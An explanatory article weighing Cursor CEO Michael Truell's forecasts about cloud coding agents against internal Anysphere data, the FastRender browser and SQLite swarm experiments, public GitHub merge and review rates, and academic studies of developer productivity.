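In mid-2025 Michael Truell forecast that AI agents would handle at least 20% of a software engineer's work by 2026. TechCrunch traced the figure to his interview with Stratechery (2025), a newsletter about the technology business.

Truell went much further in a February 2026 essay that divided AI programming into three eras: autocomplete, then agents that a developer guides step by step, and now cloud agents that work in parallel for long periods. In the third era, developers define problems and review results while agents write the code, according to the summary in Plushcap's *The third era of AI software development*. Truell expected such agents to do most development work within a year, as Wallstreetcn's *"AI Programming Star" Cursor CEO* (2026) reports.

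Anysphere's own engineers were not yet working with agents the way the company had said people would. In April 2026 Truell and Asif admitted in *Meet the new Cursor* that engineers were "still micromanaging individual agents" and jumping between windows to keep track of them. Zakariasson, who works on developer experience at Cursor, told a conference in *Building your own software factory* (2026) that only parts of the product and the organisation ran fairly autonomously. The company is less cautious on its sales page, *The AI software factory*, where it invites customers to direct fleets of agents "like teammates" and involve a person only where it matters.

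### Evidence from inside the company

In December 2025, cloud agents wrote about 10% of the PRs that Anysphere merged into its main repository, according to Hogan and Saripalli. The share was 35% when Truell published his essay in February, and more than half by July. Agents in the editor wrote code too, so the two kinds together almost certainly produce far more than 20% of Anysphere's code. But Truell's forecast was about an engineer's work, which also includes deciding what to build, reading colleagues' changes and dealing with failures. Anysphere hasn't published a figure for how much of that work agents do.

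A share of PRs also gives a spelling correction the same weight as a new payment system. It doesn't measure how many agents each engineer was running at once, so an engineer who closely watched one cloud agent at a time would raise the share as much as one who directed ten.

The figures for Projects, the feature in which a coordinator assigns work to other agents, bear more directly on the claim. Lindh reports that new users at Cursor merge 30% more PRs, and that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many. These engineers chose to use Projects, and the keenest were probably productive already. They may also have chosen it for work that divides into many small PRs. Cursor has used it for migrations of a few hundred PRs, and one engineer's project for keeping the design consistent is on track to touch 20 to 100 PRs a day. Counting PRs would also understate the work of an engineer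 who spends a month on one difficult bug.

### How customers use cloud agents

In June 2026 Cursor measured how often conversations with cloud agents led to merged code. It counted only agents that people had started, and grouped the conversations by their number of turns (a turn is one message from the user and the agent's response). About a third of one-turn conversations opened a PR, and 67% of those PRs merged. With twelve or more turns, over four fifths opened a PR and 59% of those merged. Multiplying the two rates gives the result that matters to a customer:

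- 100 one-turn conversations produce about 22 merged PRs.
- 100 conversations of twelve or more turns produce at least 47.

Cursor concludes that a few more turns help a lot, but the longer conversations also take at least twelve times as many messages. Per message, the one-turn conversations produce over four times as many merged PRs. Neither comparison shows what would happen if a user changed habits, because many short conversations are probably questions that were never meant to produce a PR, and people tend to abandon an agent that is getting nowhere. Still, users clearly don't yet usually hand over a task in one message and merge the result, and sending twelve messages to each of ten agents takes a lot of managing.

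Most customers don't run many agents at once. In Cursor's most engaged group, 86.6% of users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. These figures include people who ran only two agents at once. The gap is wider for subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. On 29 June, 81% of the most engaged group had them running, compared with 15% of the middle group.

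Output is just as uneven. According to Tech Times' *Cursor's 18-Month Data Shows Vibe Coding's Real State* (2026), developers in the top 1% write 46 times as many lines of code as the median user but merge only 15 times as many commits, so line counts overstate their lead. Both figures include work in the editor. Cursor suggests that its heaviest users may show early how others will work. That could be right, since these users have found something worth paying for, but they may have jobs that suit agents unusually well.

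### Two thousand agents build a browser

In January 2026, Anysphere also published an extreme test of its idea, in which a swarm of agents tried to build a web browser, called FastRender, from scratch. A browser is a very large program, but public standards describe in detail what it should do, and anyone can see whether a page looks right.

Planners in the swarm divided the work into tasks and could create further planners beneath them. Workers wrote the code, and at the end of each cycle a judge decided whether the project was finished (Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Wilson Lin, the engineer responsible, told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine, and that the longest run lasted about a week. Once the agents had started, people could stop them but not steer them (Willison (2026), in *Wilson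 Lin on FastRender*).

The agents wrote over a million lines of code. By 23 January the browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, but slowly. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, because one agent had disabled JavaScript support while others were still building it. The agents had also imported existing libraries for some parts, including page layout, which weakens the claim that they built the browser from scratch. Lin said he had never specified in his instructions which parts they had to write themselves.

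Truell wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and Nelle told Fortune that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it (Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The experiment was also expensive. The agents used trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. During Willison's interview, the screen for a single machine showed 12.9 billion tokens read and 514 million written in about 46 hours.

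The best-known criticism came from a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes. Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code didn't compile, meaning a computer couldn't turn it into a working program. An attempt to compile it ended with 34 errors, and none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. The criticism was fair at the time, although Willison ran the browser within days.

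Lin's interview may explain the broken commits. Anysphere let agents add code with small errors because making every commit perfect would have held up the rest of the work. Lin said that agents usually fixed an error within a few commits, so the number of errors stayed stable. With thousands of agents at work, however, something can be broken at every moment. That is tolerable in an experiment, but not in software that has to work all day, such as a shop's checkout.

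Embedding-shapes then built a rival browser in three days by directing a single Codex agent. It had 20,000 lines and could display web pages without any outside libraries for Rust, the programming language both projects used. FastRender had about 1.6 million lines, according to Willison (2026) in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. The two programs didn't have the same features, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. But it suggests that much of the swarm's effort was unnecessary, which is more damaging than the compiler errors.

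Willison had been one of the experiment's most enthusiastic observers. He had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and told readers he might have been off by three years. After seeing the smaller browser, he wrote on Hacker News that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms were worthwhile. He already used a few helper agents for problems that were easy to divide, and found they saved time.

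Anysphere has since become more candid about the result. Lin wrote in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the company had never meant outsiders to use the browser and had expected imperfect code. By July he had conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

### A second attempt, with a database

Lin (2026) makes that concession in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, which also describes a better experiment. Anysphere had its old swarm and a redesigned one each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust, working only from its documentation. Both swarms had the same models and time limit. Anysphere then scored the results on tests it had withheld from the agents.

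The new swarm did better with every choice of models. With Grok 4.5 it passed 80% of the tests in four hours, whereas the old swarm got so out of control that Anysphere paused it before its second hour. Anysphere tried using one model for everything and also having an expensive model plan while a cheap one wrote the code. All the combinations reached similar quality, but their costs varied enormously. A customer with a large job could save a lot by paying for the best model only where planning requires it.

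Much of the redesign concerned coordination. In the old swarm, agents saved their work with Git, the standard program for recording changes, at a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour. Git makes users wait for one another at certain points, which hardly matters to one developer but holds up hundreds of agents. Anysphere wrote a replacement that handles about 1,000 commits a second. The company also had to deal with what Lin calls split-brain design, in which two planners unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. At the shop, one set of agents might write a new price calculation for the checkout while another wrote a different one for the invoices.

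Lin suspects that the swarm's main advantage comes from separating planning from detailed work, rather than from running agents in parallel. A single agent on a long job has to keep track of both the overall plan and the current details, and tends to lose one of them. In a swarm, the planner never sees the details and each worker needs only its own small piece. If Lin is right, dividing a job would help even when the agents work one after another, and Projects, which divides work in the same way, would be useful on jobs far smaller than building a browser.

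The SQLite test is much stronger evidence than the browser because it included a fair comparison and a score. But it compared two swarms, so it can't show whether one good agent, given longer, would have done as well. SQLite was also a favourable choice because it has thorough documentation and its public code was probably in the models' training data. The shop has no manual that explains how refunds should work. A database that fails a fifth of its tests also isn't ready to store the shop's orders.

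### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

Outsiders can check some of this on public GitHub, where Cursor's cloud agents label their PRs. Amplifying, a research group that tracks coding agents, counted 858,450 of these PRs between 24 August and 18 October 2026 and found that users had merged 72.7% of them (Amplifying's *Cursor*). The rate for the previous eight weeks was 64.6%, according to an earlier version of the same page. That earlier rate is within the 59–67% that Cursor reported for June, so the company's merge rates look credible.

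A merge proves only that someone accepted the change, so Amplifying also looks for a human reviewer other than the PR's author. It found one for 77.8% of merged PRs in repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (a star is a user's bookmark), but for only 35.8% across all repositories in the sample. The difference makes sense, since a person working alone on a hobby project has no colleague to ask. That person may well read the change before merging it, but Amplifying would find no trace of a review.

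The review figures are much shakier than the merge rate. Amplifying took its timings from just 120 merged PRs, and its results have moved a lot between two readings about two months apart:

| Measure | August 2026 reading | October 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|
| PRs merged | 64.6% | 72.7% |
| Human review, significant repositories | 70.7% | 77.8% |
| Human review, all sampled repositories | 40% | 35.8% |
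| Median time to merge, with human review | 11.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Merged PRs that change a test file | 40% | 55.8% |

Reviewers can't really have become six times as fast, especially as the two samples of 120 covered overlapping weeks. Amplifying's broader count found GitHub reviews of any kind, including those by bots, on only 7% of merged Cursor PRs, so the true rate of human review across public repositories may be far below 35.8%. None of these numbers covers private repositories, where companies do most of their work.

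The same data offer a rough check on Truell's forecast that agents would soon do most development. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found an AI agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public PRs, and on 30.1% of October's PRs in the 32 programming languages it follows. Many agents leave no mark, so the real share is higher. But most of the marked PRs came from Anthropic's Claude Code, which developers often run on their own computers and supervise as it works. Truell's one-year forecast runs until February 2027, and public data don't yet show that his third era has become the normal way to write software.

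Users of other agents merge a larger share of their PRs, 91.1% for Claude Code and 84.7% for Codex. This doesn't mean Cursor's agents are worse, because a developer who has worked through a change with a local agent usually opens a PR only when satisfied with it, while a cloud agent may open one before anyone has looked at the change.

### Do developers finish more work?

Most academic research on Cursor concerns the editor. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that organisations merged 39% more PRs after Cursor's agent arrived, according to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's own account of the study. Users asked for code in nearly two thirds of first messages to the agent, LeadDev reports, and for things like explanations and plans in the rest. Experienced developers were more likely to plan first and accepted more of the agent's code (RDEL's *What skills become most valuable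 when developers work with AI agents?*). That fits Truell's idea that defining the problem is becoming the important skill, but these developers were each working alongside one agent rather than directing many.

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Kästner and colleagues (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor worked faster in the short term but had more complex code in the long term, which is harder to change safely. If an agent fixes the voucher bug by adding a third copy of the price calculation, the shop gets its fix sooner, but the next developer has three places to correct. The study came out in November 2025, before Anysphere's agents could test their work on a desktop, and it covers Cursor as a whole.

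METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers, who mainly used Cursor's editor, chose 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor was 38% faster with AI, but a single developer's result is weak evidence.

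That result is now out of date. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error include the possibility of no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30–50% of developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Others worked the way Anysphere promotes, doing something else while an agent ran. They couldn't say how long each task had taken, so the benefits of working this way are hard to measure.

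Surveys are easier to run than trials but less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents' estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were mostly lower, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

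*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the most relevant study for cloud agents, though the asynchronous agents it covers are GitHub Copilot's and OpenAI's Codex, not Cursor's. It followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding asynchronous agents brought it to 180%. The last step is useful but far short of a new era, since it raised commits by about 17%, from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original number, for developers who already used the other tools.

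The gains were also smaller at the stages closer to the customer. Developers worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases of finished software. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for asynchronous agents, which can't release software themselves, so the 30% comes from the earlier tools. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use didn't.

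Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work that humans still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human work is 0.25. This number measures how easily AI's output can replace the human work, and zero means not at all. If code and human effort mattered equally to a release (an invented simplification), doubling the code with the same human effort would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by 26%. Ten agents can fix ten bugs at the shop in an hour, but if one developer has time to check only four of the fixes, the other six wait for review.

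For the same reason, Cursor's advertisement that NVIDIA now commits three times as much code is weak evidence of how much more software NVIDIA finishes. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, also sees verification becoming the biggest bottleneck as Grok Build runs more agents in parallel. Anysphere's video recordings, Bugbot and Rollouts are all attempts to ease this bottleneck. The study by Demirer and colleagues appeared in May 2026, too early to cover Projects or Rollouts, and it does not directly measure software quality.
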